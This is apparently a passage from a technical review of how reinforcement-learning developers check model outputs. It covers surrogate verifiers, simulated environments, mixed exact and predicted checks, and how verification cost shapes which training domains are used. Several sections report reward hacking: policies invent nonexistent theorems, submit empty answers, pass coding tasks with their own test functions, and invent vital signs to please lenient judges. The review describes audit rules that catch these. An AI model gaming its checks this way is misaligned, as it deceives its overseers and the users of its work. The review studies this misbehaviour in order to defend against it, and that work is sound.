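A policy can also learn to write tests instead of programs. To reward it, the verifier must check whether a new test runs and whether it catches faults that the existing tests miss. *Mutation testing* measures this by introducing small faults, called mutants, into the program and checking whether a test fails. For example, a mutant might replace "less than" with "less than or equal to". If a program has 100 mutants and its test suite takes five seconds, checking one new test can take more than eight minutes.

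In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, from the source code and the tests, whether a new test runs successfully, whether it covers more lines of code and whether it catches more mutants. The team labelled 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go by running them.

The best model, with 7 billion parameters, reached an average F1 score of 0.69 on the three predictions, compared with 0.59 without the extra training. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On newer projects with tests written by other language models, the model's scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.71.

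The next table shows how many of the tests GPT-5 wrote were useful, meaning that they ran and improved either coverage or mutant detection.

| Language | Useful when run | Predicted to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
| Python | 19% | 28% |
| All | 36% | 33% |

The model's overall prediction is close to the actual rate only because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Java, it predicted that 27% of the tests were useful when only 7% were, so roughly three quarters or more of its positive predictions were wrong. A policy trained on Java with this reward would get most of its credit for useless tests.

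A 22-billion-parameter version of the model made all its predictions in less than three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days. But Bruches and colleagues don't say how many machines each method used, and they haven't tried the model as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Simulating the whole environment

A language model can also replace the software that runs an agent's commands during a rollout. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) did this for office tasks that involve files, calendars and email. After each policy action, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote what the software might have returned. Its prompt contained the tool descriptions, the history so far and one example rollout. At the end, o4-mini also decided whether the policy had completed the task.

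The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on tasks with one application and tested it on tasks with two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in simulation produced the better policy, which Li, Inan and colleagues attribute to more helpful feedback. In one example, the real software returned a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini generated one saying that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the policy then corrected its plan. Better error messages in the real software might have helped just as much. The gap is also uncertain because the test set seems small. Most published scores for two applications are multiples of 1/51, which suggests 51 tasks. If so, the two trained policies differ there by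 only two tasks.

For repository tasks, a simulator would have to predict what a large project does when it runs. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by simulating only part of the environment. A simple sandbox handles reading, searching and editing files, which takes little compute and has to be exact. When the agent runs a program, a trained model predicts the output and any error messages. At the end, another model writes a predicted test report and then a verdict.

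Fine-tuning without running any project code raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning added another 3 points. Both simulation models are given a correct patch that the agent doesn't have. This should make their predictions more accurate, but it might also put hints about the solution in the simulated error messages.

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a simulator on recorded rollouts from real environments. For a shopping website, it produces a list of the items on a page instead of the page's full code. They report that training entirely in simulation matched GRPO in the real environment. Starting in simulation and finishing in the real environment gave results more than 40% better than training only in the real environment, with less than a tenth of the real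 data.

Simulated experience also works for fine-tuning. In *From Word to World* (2025), 1,000 successful simulated rollouts were as useful as 1,000 real ones in a science game, and using all 2,000 was better. But a policy can learn things from a simulator that aren't true of the real system. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists factual errors, simplified tasks and a narrow range of situations among the weaknesses of artificial environments.

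### What each method saves

| Method | Real execution still needed | Sandboxes during rollouts | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM with tests | Labels and every final check | Full project | None |
| SWE-RM alone | Labels for about 100,000 rollouts | Full project | Final checks |
| Dockerless | Labels for patches on 3,700 tasks | One minimal image for all tasks | Building each new project and its tests |
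| RM-RF | Labels for 22,285 tests | None if the policy writes each test in one go | Builds and mutation testing |
| SWE-World | Recorded commands and test results | Files only | Building each new project and running its code |
| Office simulation with o4-mini | Example rollouts | None | Building the environment |

Replacing only the final check saves little money on repository tasks. At the Amazon prices given earlier, the average 35.9-second check in Du and colleagues' runs costs the same as 0.18 to 0.36 seconds of B200 GPU time. A reward model is cheaper only if it scores a rollout in less GPU time than that. SWE-RM might come close, because it processes the rollout once and writes a single word.

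Dockerless almost certainly costs more than running the tests. It scores each patch twice, with two to four agents each time. In its training examples, each agent took 4 to 30 turns. If it behaves similarly during reinforcement learning, one reward takes 16 to 240 turns, while the policy's own rollout is limited to 150. It also took longer than the tests in the timings described earlier.

Avoiding test execution can save even less time when programs are short. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) replaced tests with static checking, which looks for defects without running the code and needs no surrogate. This cut the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

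Building the surrogate also takes compute. Training SWE-RM took about 20 hours on four H100 servers, or roughly 640 GPU-hours if each server has eight GPUs. Labelling 100,000 rollouts takes as many test runs as 98 steps of the team's reinforcement learning, and generating those rollouts takes far more compute than testing them. A surrogate built for a single run would therefore probably use more compute than it saves, unless the rollouts and labels already exist from earlier work.

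Simulating the environment with a language model can also take more compute than running it. In the office experiment, a rollout could last 40 rounds, and each round required a call to o4-mini. A sandbox could often run the same command in a fraction of a second on a CPU.

The larger reduction is in engineering effort. Du and colleagues had to build and test more than 22,000 candidate tasks before training. With Dockerless, a new task needs only the project's files, a description of the fault and a correct patch, so developers can also train on projects that they can't build or that have no usable tests. They still need some projects that run, to label the surrogate's training data and to measure how often the surrogate is wrong.

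## Mixing predicted verdicts with exact checks

A surrogate verifier is trained on outputs from earlier policies, but during reinforcement learning it scores a policy that changes in response to those scores. If it wrongly accepts some kind of output, the policy is rewarded for that output and produces more of it. Developers can limit this by running the exact check on some rollouts and using predicted verdicts for the rest.

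### Why an accurate surrogate can fail during training

Suppose a surrogate for Lean judges 99% of a policy's proofs correctly, and its only mistake is to accept invalid proofs that cite plausible but nonexistent theorems. On a problem the policy can't solve, one attempt in 100 is wrongly accepted this way, so about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one. It is usually the only accepted rollout in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The remaining groups have no effect because every rollout in them fails. All the learning on this problem therefore pushes the policy towards inventing theorems, and the surrogate becomes less accurate as invented theorems become more common.

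The same mistake does less harm on problems the policy can solve, because correct proofs earn the same reward and are far more frequent.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that almost all published error rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs. In one study, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In another, training against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout. A verifier that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every replication, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

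### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues at EPFL, whose Lean checks took 40% of each training step, built surrogates to shorten that wait. They ran Lean on 4.84 million programs, of which 44.8% were valid. Some were public proofs, and others were new attempts by a language model at the same theorems, which added more invalid examples. The team trained three models on the results:

- **An encoder** with 395 million parameters reads the program once and predicts whether it is valid.
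- **A one-token classifier** with 8 billion parameters answers "true" or "false", and the probabilities of the two words give a score.
- **A feedback model** with 4 billion parameters copies the program and inserts what Lean would report, namely the goals that remain before each tactic and any error message. A predicted error counts as a rejection.

The two-stage evaluator combines the classifier and the feedback model. The classifier rejects proofs that score below 0.5, and the feedback model examines the rest, about 65% of the total. A proof passes only if both accept it.

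| Evaluator | Accuracy | Proofs per second on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 58.6% | 264 |
| One-token classifier | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| Feedback model | 85.1% | 3.3 |
| Two-stage evaluator | 87.8% | 3.5 |

The accuracy figures come from 68,932 attempts by three public provers. Of these, 40.8% were valid, so rejecting every attempt would have been right 59.2% of the time, slightly more often than the encoder. The two-stage evaluator accepts 97.4% of valid proofs. Its overall accuracy implies that it also accepts about 19% of invalid ones.

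Most of the feedback model's output repeats its input, so the system proposes the next eight tokens by copying them from the program, and the model checks them together instead of writing them one at a time. This makes the model about three times as fast, and without the speedup it would be too slow to be useful.

The feedback model made one mistake similar to the example above on a proof that cited `orderOf_conj`, a theorem that doesn't exist in Mathlib. Lean stopped at the citation with an error, but the feedback model continued to the end and predicted that the proof was valid. Mathlib contains so many theorems that a plausible name is hard to tell from a real one.

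### Running Lean and the evaluator together

The hybrid protocol uses the GPUs while they would otherwise wait for Lean:

1. When generation ends, the eight GPUs unload the prover, and 64 Lean workers start checking the 1,024 proofs with the usual 60-second limit.
2. Each GPU loads the classifier and scores 128 proofs, then loads the feedback model for those that pass.
3. After about 90 seconds, all the predictions are ready. The system keeps the Lean verdicts that have arrived, about 43%, and cancels the other checks.
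4. Predictions fill the gaps, except that proofs with no code or with forbidden constructs always fail.

At the speeds measured on the benchmark, a GPU scores 128 proofs in about 35 seconds, so much of the 90 seconds probably goes to loading and unloading models.

With Lean alone, scoring took 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step. The hybrid protocol cut the step to 720 seconds. The table shows how the resulting provers performed on miniF2F after one pass through the training problems. Lean checked all the final proofs.

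| Source of rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean only, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| The same, second random seed | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Two-stage evaluator only | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and one-token classifier | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and encoder | 48.4% | 63.1% |

The hybrid run did about as well as the run with Lean alone and took 34 hours instead of 50. The earlier run with a 13-second Lean limit took as long per step as the hybrid run but reached only 59.8% pass@1. Unlike a short limit, the evaluator can still reward slow proofs, and it accepted 80.1% of the valid proofs that had reached the 60-second limit.

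The exact verdicts account for part of the result, since pass@1 was about three points lower without them. They also make the rewards more accurate. In a replay of 24,576 recorded rollouts, the hybrid rewards agreed with Lean on 92.5% of proofs, compared with 86.2% for the evaluator alone. But with the encoder, a weak evaluator, the policy ended up worse than before training, even though around a third of the proofs received exact verdicts.

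### How the evaluators' errors grew

To measure drift, Milikic and colleagues continued the three hybrid runs to step 250 and later ran Lean on every rollout from three of the steps. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each evaluator accepted in its own run.

| Evaluator | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage evaluator | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| One-token classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
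| Encoder | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Fewer invalid proofs earned reward than this, because Lean's verdict replaced the prediction whenever it arrived in time. If Lean finished checking valid and invalid proofs equally often, about 10% of invalid proofs earned reward at step 25 of the two-stage run and 16% at step 250.

An evaluator's error rate could rise even if the policy isn't exploiting it. As a prover improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler, and the evaluator could miss more of them even in a run where only Lean gives rewards. Exploitation is the more likely explanation for the encoder because the policy got worse. At step 125, the encoder accepted nearly everything but was right only 29% of the time, so roughly 70% of the proofs in that batch must have been invalid. The cause is less clear for the two-stage evaluator. Measuring its error rate on rollouts from a Lean-only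 run at the same steps would help to separate the two explanations.

The miniF2F scores come from about step 170, so they don't show whether the policy was still improving at step 250. The two-stage evaluator's error rate rose more slowly after step 125, but a much longer run could still expose new weaknesses.

The evaluator stayed fixed throughout. Milikic and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, retraining it between runs on the Lean verdicts that the hybrid protocol already collects, which would be about 75,000 per pass through the problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) alternates between training a reward surrogate and training the policy, but warns that the policy may still find actions that the surrogate overrates. The Lean verdicts would come disproportionately from proofs that are quick to check, so retraining on them might not correct the evaluator's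 errors on slow proofs.

### When the hybrid protocol saves time

The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter prover, a single pass through the problems and only 64 Lean workers. Larger pools may gain less, as Milikic and colleagues expect. If scoring finished within the 60-second limit, every verdict would come from Lean and a step would take about 690 seconds, compared with 720 for the hybrid protocol.

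The evaluator's speed advantage over Lean also depends on which proofs are being checked. The team's Lean pool handled 0.84 proofs per second while labelling the benchmark, about a quarter of the two-stage evaluator's speed on one GPU. In a separate test on 10,000 proofs from a public collection, a similar pool checked about 5.6 per second, faster than the evaluator.

Training the classifier and the feedback model took about 728 GPU-hours, and each hybrid run saves about 130, so the total savings exceed the training time in the sixth run. This excludes labelling the 4.84 million programs, which took about 28 times as many Lean checks as one training run needs.

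### Choosing which outputs to label before training

Developers can also use exact checks to correct a surrogate before training starts. The obvious outputs to check are samples from the untrained policy, but these may not contain the errors that training will amplify. In a common mathematical model of reinforcement learning,

probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(β × score)

where β measures how strongly training pursues the score. Suppose 0.1% of the untrained policy's outputs are wrong but overrated, and their extra score multiplied by β is 8. Checking 100 random outputs would miss all of them 90% of the time. Training would then multiply their weight by e⁸, or about 3,000, and they would make up 75% of the trained policy's outputs.

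Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling* to find such errors. Developers first train a trial policy against the uncorrected surrogate and draw outputs from it. They keep each output with a probability proportional to

1 / (s + (1 − s)e^(−2βM))

where s is the output's probability under the trial policy and M is the largest error they expect in the surrogate's scores. They then run the exact check on the outputs they kept, correct the surrogate and train the original policy against it.

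The formula favours outputs that the trial policy still rarely produces. If e^(2βM) is 20, a drawn output with a probability of 1% is about nine times as likely to be kept as one with a probability of 50%. This helps when the surrogate overrates several kinds of output by different amounts, because the trial policy concentrates on the most overrated kind. In a simulation with four such errors, labelling plain samples from the trial policy corrected only the largest, while envelope sampling found all four.

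The paper's main experiments use language-model judges. In one, a model answers trivia questions after a user has suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues used the formula above to calculate the effect of training, rather than actually training the model.

| Labels used to correct the judge | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
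| 256 from the untrained model | 33.5% |
| 256 from envelope sampling | 2.1% |

The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, so samples from it rarely contained the answers that the judge overrated. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 when sampling from the untrained model.

The other experiment trained a model to write medical notes from recorded conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, even if the patient's vital signs were invented. When the judge was corrected with eight labelled notes from the untrained model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented values, compared with 1.0% when the eight notes came from envelope sampling. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the "true" labels in place of physicians. In a shorter version of this experiment, plain samples from the trial policy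 worked about as well as envelope sampling.

The argument against sampling from the untrained policy doesn't depend on the type of judge, so it should also apply to surrogates for Lean or test suites. Exact labels are much easier to get from these tools than from physicians, so developers could use thousands instead of eight. The weighting may matter less for a surrogate that only passes or fails outputs, because all accepted outputs earn the same reward.

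In the medical experiment, a language model used the labels to correct the judge by rewriting its instructions. The surrogate is a classifier, so developers would have to retrain it instead. A few hundred new labels may have little effect alongside 4.84 million old ones unless they get extra weight.

The trial policy also takes a lot of compute. For the EPFL prover, a hybrid run takes about 270 GPU-hours, twice what it saves compared with using Lean alone. Rollouts from an earlier hybrid run could be used instead, because the policy in that run has already adapted to the surrogate.

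### Spending a fixed number of exact checks

During training, the system has to decide which rollouts in each batch get an exact check. The table compares five rules.

| Rule | Rollouts checked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the slowest | Those whose checks finish first | Misses wrong outputs that are slow to check |
| Random audit | A random share of accepted rollouts | Misses most errors if the budget is small |
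| Most uncertain first | Those with scores near the threshold | Misses wrong outputs with high scores |
| Highest score first | Those with the highest scores | Spends many checks on correct work |
| Fewest passes first | Accepted rollouts in groups with few passes | Misses errors in groups with many passes |

The hybrid protocol effectively drops the slowest checks and those still in the queue. The checks that finish use about 13 seconds of worker time each, half the batch average, so the workers return about twice as many verdicts per second as they would if they checked the whole batch. The policy could learn to write slow, invalid proofs that only the evaluator judges, but Lean's share stayed near 43% in the two-stage run, so there is no sign that it did.

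Checking the most uncertain rollouts makes sense if the scores are reliable, since a proof scored 0.5 is much more likely to be misjudged than one scored 0.95. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) takes a related approach in which the system accepts a verdict, runs a second verifier or excludes the rollout from the update, within a budget for extra checks. But exploitation can make high scores unreliable. By step 250 of the run with the one-token classifier, 74.1% of invalid proofs scored above its threshold of 0.86, so an audit of proofs scored near 0.5 would have missed all of them.

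Checking the highest-scoring rollouts first would catch such errors, though it is mainly useful for finding one correct result among many attempts. In Milikic and colleagues' test on university-level theorems, each theorem had about 27 attempts. For theorems with at least one valid proof, checking the evaluator's top-ranked attempt in Lean found a valid proof 57.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random attempt. With eight checks per theorem, the figures were 89.6% and 87.7%. In training, checking the highest-scoring rollouts first could use up the available checks on easy problems, where most high-scoring rollouts are correct.

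Checking the groups with the fewest passes first helps find the errors that would change the policy most. Suppose four groups of eight rollouts each contain one wrongly accepted rollout and no correct ones, while four other groups of eight each contain seven correct rollouts. The surrogate accepts 32 rollouts, and the budget allows eight exact checks. Checking eight accepted rollouts at random finds one of the four errors on average, while starting with the groups that have the fewest passes finds all four in the first four checks. Each of those errors would have had an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for a wrongly accepted rollout in a group with seven passes.

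In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on coding problems where the policy could pass by supplying its own test function. The strong check was the problem's real test suite, and the budget covered a third of the accepted rollouts. At the start of training, the policy cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps. When the groups to check were chosen at random, the policy still cheated in 36 to 52% of rollouts at the end of training. Random selection also used about twice as many checks, because the budget grew with the number of accepted rollouts.

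When an exact check shows that a predicted pass was wrong, the reward assigned to that rollout matters as much as the choice of which rollouts to check. If a pass earns 1 and an ordinary failure 0, changing the wrong pass's reward to 0 can leave the whole group with equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues instead use the equivalent of −1, which changes the rollout's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65. With a reward of 0, checking groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups.

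A random audit can also compensate for the errors it misses by penalizing those it catches more heavily. If it checks a share p of accepted rollouts, a caught error gets a reward of

1 − 1/p

With p = 0.28, this is −2.57. The 72% of errors that the audit misses each get a reward of 1, so the average reward for an error is about zero, the same as if the system had checked every rollout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses similar weights to estimate how an update would change the rate of wrongly accepted outputs.

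GRPO undermines this correction when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the advantage of a single caught error can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty, and every other rollout gets about +0.38, including any errors the audit missed. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, on arithmetic puzzles, these weighted random audits reduced cheating, but the policy solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer held-out problems than with the fewest-passes rule under the same budget rule. Checking every accepted rollout gave results within about two points of the fewest-passes rule, which used 28% as many checks.

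In both experiments, the weak check was a program that the policy could exploit, and the analysis assumes that this check accepts all correct work. Learned surrogates also reject some correct outputs. In the replay of recorded rollouts, the two-stage evaluator rejected 14.9% of valid proofs, which audits of accepted rollouts can't recover. A system with a learned surrogate would therefore have to use some of its audits on rejected rollouts, as with the gates of a cascade.

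Developers also need to check some randomly chosen rollouts to measure drift, because rollouts chosen for their scores or pass counts give a distorted error rate. If the true false-positive rate is about 20%, a random sample with 250 invalid outputs estimates it to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the one-token classifier's rise from 37% to 57%, but it could miss the two-stage evaluator's rise from 26% to 29%.

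## How cost affects which domains are trained

The cost of verification depends on how many verdicts a run needs and how long each one takes. Suppose a run has 500 steps and uses the batch size of the EPFL Lean run, 128 prompts per step with eight rollouts each. It needs 500 × 128 × 8 = 512,000 verdicts.

At the Amazon list price given earlier, $4.75 per hour for 96 virtual cores, a core-hour costs about five cents. The table shows the totals if each check uses one core. The last column shows the time checking adds to a synchronous run if every check in a batch has its own core and starts after generation ends.

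| Time per check | Core-hours | Price | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 142 | $7 | 8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 85,333 | $4,200 | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 12.3 million | $608,000 | 500 days |

In the Lean run, generation and the update took about 630 seconds per step on eight GPUs. Over 500 steps, that is 700 GPU-hours, or about $14,000 at the B200 price of $20 per GPU-hour. One-second checks add almost nothing to that cost. Ten-minute checks cost 30% as much as the GPUs, and one-day checks cost 43 times as much.

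### Delay becomes a problem before money does

A large company could pay $608,000 for a training run, but waiting 500 days for the result would be impractical, and more processors wouldn't shorten the wait. If the eight GPUs stay reserved during the wait, they cost $160 per hour, compared with $51 per hour for 1,024 cores, one for each check in a batch.

Asynchronous training can shorten the wait by at most a factor of the staleness limit plus one. If each check takes a day, 500 steps take at least 250 days with a staleness limit of one version and at least 29 days with a limit of 16.

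*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large run of this kind, in which the AI company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Asynchronous training can therefore handle a few very long rollouts, but training would be much harder if every rollout took a day to check.

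For a developer of this size, checks that take minutes are a minor expense. Running 100 million ten-minute checks would occupy about 25,000 cores for four weeks and cost about $825,000. One-day checks would occupy 3.6 million cores for the same period and cost about $119 million. The GPUs would cost about $141 million at the B200 list price, though Reflection used a newer type and may have paid less.

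### Filters that remove slow tasks

Mathematics and short programs take little compute to check and are common in training. The most direct evidence that the first fact helps cause the second is that some developers remove tasks because they are slow or difficult to run.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) excludes three Python repositories known for unreliable network access, very long test suites or failed builds. *SWE-Next* (2026) keeps a repository only if its setup and tests fit the time and resource budgets typical of continuous integration, the automatic testing that projects run after each change. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model to reject tasks that an agent couldn't finish in a reasonable time, such as an hour, on a single machine without a GPU.

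Some time limits are much stricter. Bruches and colleagues excluded tests that ran for more than 30 seconds from the data for their test-prediction model. *TAM-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining tests, requires the whole test suite to finish within 30 seconds.

Developers also remove tasks that depend on the network. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) trains agents to operate desktop software and uses 222 of the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. It leaves out browser tasks because the team's network connection was unstable, and tasks that combine several applications because files were often missing. *Let It Flow* (2025) removes coding-agent tasks that rely on outside services with rate limits or blocked addresses. Both papers cite unreliable results, not the price of running the tasks, as the reason.

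A time limit during training can exclude slow tasks without anyone removing them, because a task that no rollout can finish in time contributes nothing to training. *Endless Terminals* (2026) stops each environment after five minutes to collect rollouts faster, and Yuan and colleagues also limit the agent to five minutes. Beam's median rollout took 12 minutes, so a five-minute limit would have cut off more than half of its rollouts.

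A later filter may discard the task as too hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that strict time and memory limits can make tasks look harder than they are. *Let It Flow* cut about 60,000 candidate tasks to about 2,000, mainly by measuring how often several models solved them. Pass rates alone can't show whether the models lacked skill or time, so difficulty filters may hide some of the effect of cost.

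These filters show that running costs influence which repositories and terminal tasks developers use, but not that developers avoid either kind of work altogether.

### What limited the Dafny experiment

Tan says he chose a 7-billion-parameter model because generating long responses, sampling several per prompt and running the verifier on each made much larger models impractical on about eight GPUs.

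The verifier was probably a small part of this cost. Even if each of the first run's roughly 200,000 calls had taken 30 seconds on one core, they would have used about 1,660 core-hours, or $82 at the Amazon price. The later run, with a 30-billion-parameter model, could need four times as many calls per rollout, but it used Tinker, a hosted training service. Access to GPUs therefore seems to have been the main constraint, limiting the size of the model rather than the choice of domain.

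### Slow domains that developers train on anyway

Repository tasks are among the most common training domains despite the high cost of checking them, so cost alone does not decide which domains developers use. Ye and colleagues trained on 32 coding tasks at a time, with 32 rollouts per task and up to 500 turns per rollout. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a store of more than 20,000 images with preinstalled repositories, which lets sandboxes start almost immediately.

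Developers sometimes respond to expensive checks by changing the reward instead of the domain. Masud and colleagues cite SWE-RL, which scores a patch by its similarity to the known solution rather than by running tests.

Developers also train on machine-learning engineering despite its slow checks, but this slowness can affect what the policy learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), the average running time of the policy's programs fell sharply during training. On one task, the policy settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods performed better. According to the paper, running many agents in parallel favours quick programs because slow ones often time out.

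Developers may also choose not to train on a domain even when its checks take little compute. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering parcels by truck. A program called VAL can check any plan automatically, but Belcamino and colleagues report that earlier work mostly used it to filter or repair plans and rarely to train models.

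A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on VAL's verdicts learned the kinds of puzzle it had practised, but solved none from two new kinds. If this is typical, planning puzzles may be unpopular because the skill doesn't transfer, however little compute the checks take.

Reflection reports better transfer from cheap domains to expensive ones. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, about a quarter of the run used only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and scores on software-engineering benchmarks held steady during that time. Scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks. Without a comparison run, we can't tell which tasks caused the improvement. But if training on cheap domains does improve performance on expensive ones, developers have another reason to prefer the cheap ones.

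### Trustworthy checks and commercial demand

A shortage of good tasks could also explain why training concentrates on a few domains. Ye and colleagues say that a central challenge is obtaining a broad supply of tasks with trustworthy verifiers. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and ended with 32,079 tasks. The first large cut removed pull requests without tests. An agent then tried to set up each remaining repository, and only about 20% worked after one attempt.

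Checking the candidates took 583,809 builds and about 26,400 hours of machine time. If each build used two virtual cores and 8 GiB of memory, as Amazon's coding sandboxes do, the machine time would cost between $2,600 and $5,300. The set-up agent also made about 535,000 calls to a language model. Missing tests and failed installations still probably ruled out far more tasks than the cost of running them did.

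The supply of terminal tasks is even smaller. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) collected 47,678 public environments and kept only 127 after checking their quality and whether they could be solved. The cost of running them doesn't seem to have been the main concern, since the evaluation gave each task 32 cores and up to four hours.

Developers who explain their choices mostly cite the reliability of the reward. Reflection reduced several million tasks to about one million by keeping only those with noise-free rewards and a suitable level of difficulty. Of the mathematics questions, it kept only those with a numeric or symbolic answer that a program can compare, and dropped those that ask for a proof or an explanation. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) also excludes proofs, along with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, to avoid rewarding guesses and to ensure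 that results can be verified. A third of its 150,000 training problems are mathematics, a third coding, and the rest are divided equally between logic and science.

Reliability and cost are hard to separate completely. Mathematicians could grade proofs written in ordinary language, but paying them to grade 512,000 of them would be extremely expensive. When a developer says that a task has no reliable check, they may mean that none is available at an acceptable price.

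Commercial demand also favours coding. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that AI developers want coding environments more than any other type. They believe that buyers acquire failed startups to get their private code, which can be turned into new tasks.

The analysts' figures for other domains suggest that developers will pay a lot for useful environments. A copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. That would pay for about 2.4 million ten-minute checks, each on one core. A company that spends this much on one website is unlikely to reject a valuable domain because its checks take ten minutes. Many of the claims about the market are the analysts' own estimates.

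### What small and large developers can afford

University groups have far fewer processors for checking than AI companies do. The EPFL team ran 64 Lean workers on a shared cluster, Yuan and colleagues trained with 128 sandboxes at a time, and *VerlTool* (2025) describes a pool of eight servers with 64 cores each. By contrast, Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once.

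The table shows how long pools of these sizes would take to run 512,000 checks if every worker or sandbox had one core and was always busy.

| Cores | One-second checks | Ten-minute checks | One-day checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.2 hours | 56 days | 22 years |
| 128 | 1.1 hours | 28 days | 11 years |
| 512 | 17 minutes | 7 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 51 seconds | 8.5 hours | 51 days |

A small group can train on mathematics or short programs with its own machines, but checks that take ten minutes each would occupy those machines for weeks. It could instead rent enough cores to run these checks for about $4,200. A large developer has enough cores, but delay still limits it, because a synchronous run would spend 3.5 days waiting for ten-minute checks and 500 days waiting for one-day checks.

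Disk access, as well as processor time, can limit small groups. *VerlTool* reports that the main bottleneck was reading and writing disks while containers started. To keep training stable, the team gave its sandboxes more processors and memory than they needed. It also limited each reward computation to five minutes and each rollout to 20 minutes, so tasks with ten-minute checks would have failed.

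Large developers can also produce tasks more easily. Huang and colleagues describe how agents at DeepSeek build new environments on the same platform that later runs them in training. The system saves the state of each finished environment and reuses it, so images don't need a separate build process. DeepSeek considers it impractical to build this many environments by hand. Reflection also buys tasks from vendors and describes these tasks as high in quality but expensive. A university group may be able to rent processors for one run but would find it harder to match this supply of tasks.

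### Long simulations and laboratory experiments

Laboratory science is the domain where cost is most likely to determine whether models are trained. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and note that many take days. A training run with 512,000 experiments would cost about $51 million at $100 per experiment and $512 million at $1,000. A company would also need enough equipment and staff to run about 1,000 experiments per training step.

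According to Kourabi and Patel, Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to train an AI scientist, plans to reduce the number of physical experiments by having its models first test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators. Only the most promising ideas would reach the company's laboratory. If one idea in 1,000 got that far, the run would need 512 physical experiments instead of 512,000. Those 512 experiments would cost $51,000 to $512,000 in total. Kourabi and Patel don't report results from a training run.

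The evidence that cost keeps developers out of domains where testing is expensive is only circumstantial. Laboratory experiments are expensive and rarely used in training, but they may also be rarely used because laboratory science has few ready-made tasks and its published results often disagree. Developers rarely explain why they left out a domain, so a decision based on cost may leave no public record. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors build chip-design environments, but it is unclear how often training includes the slowest engineering simulations.

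Developers can also avoid expensive experiments by turning science into questions with known answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using a language model to rewrite posts from science forums in this way. For example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a request for the formula alone. Another model can then compare the policy's answer with the known one at little cost. Physics made up 17% of Reflection's final pool of mathematics and science tasks, chemistry 11% and biology 4%. Questions with known answers provide practice in scientific reasoning, but not in designing experiments whose results are unknown.
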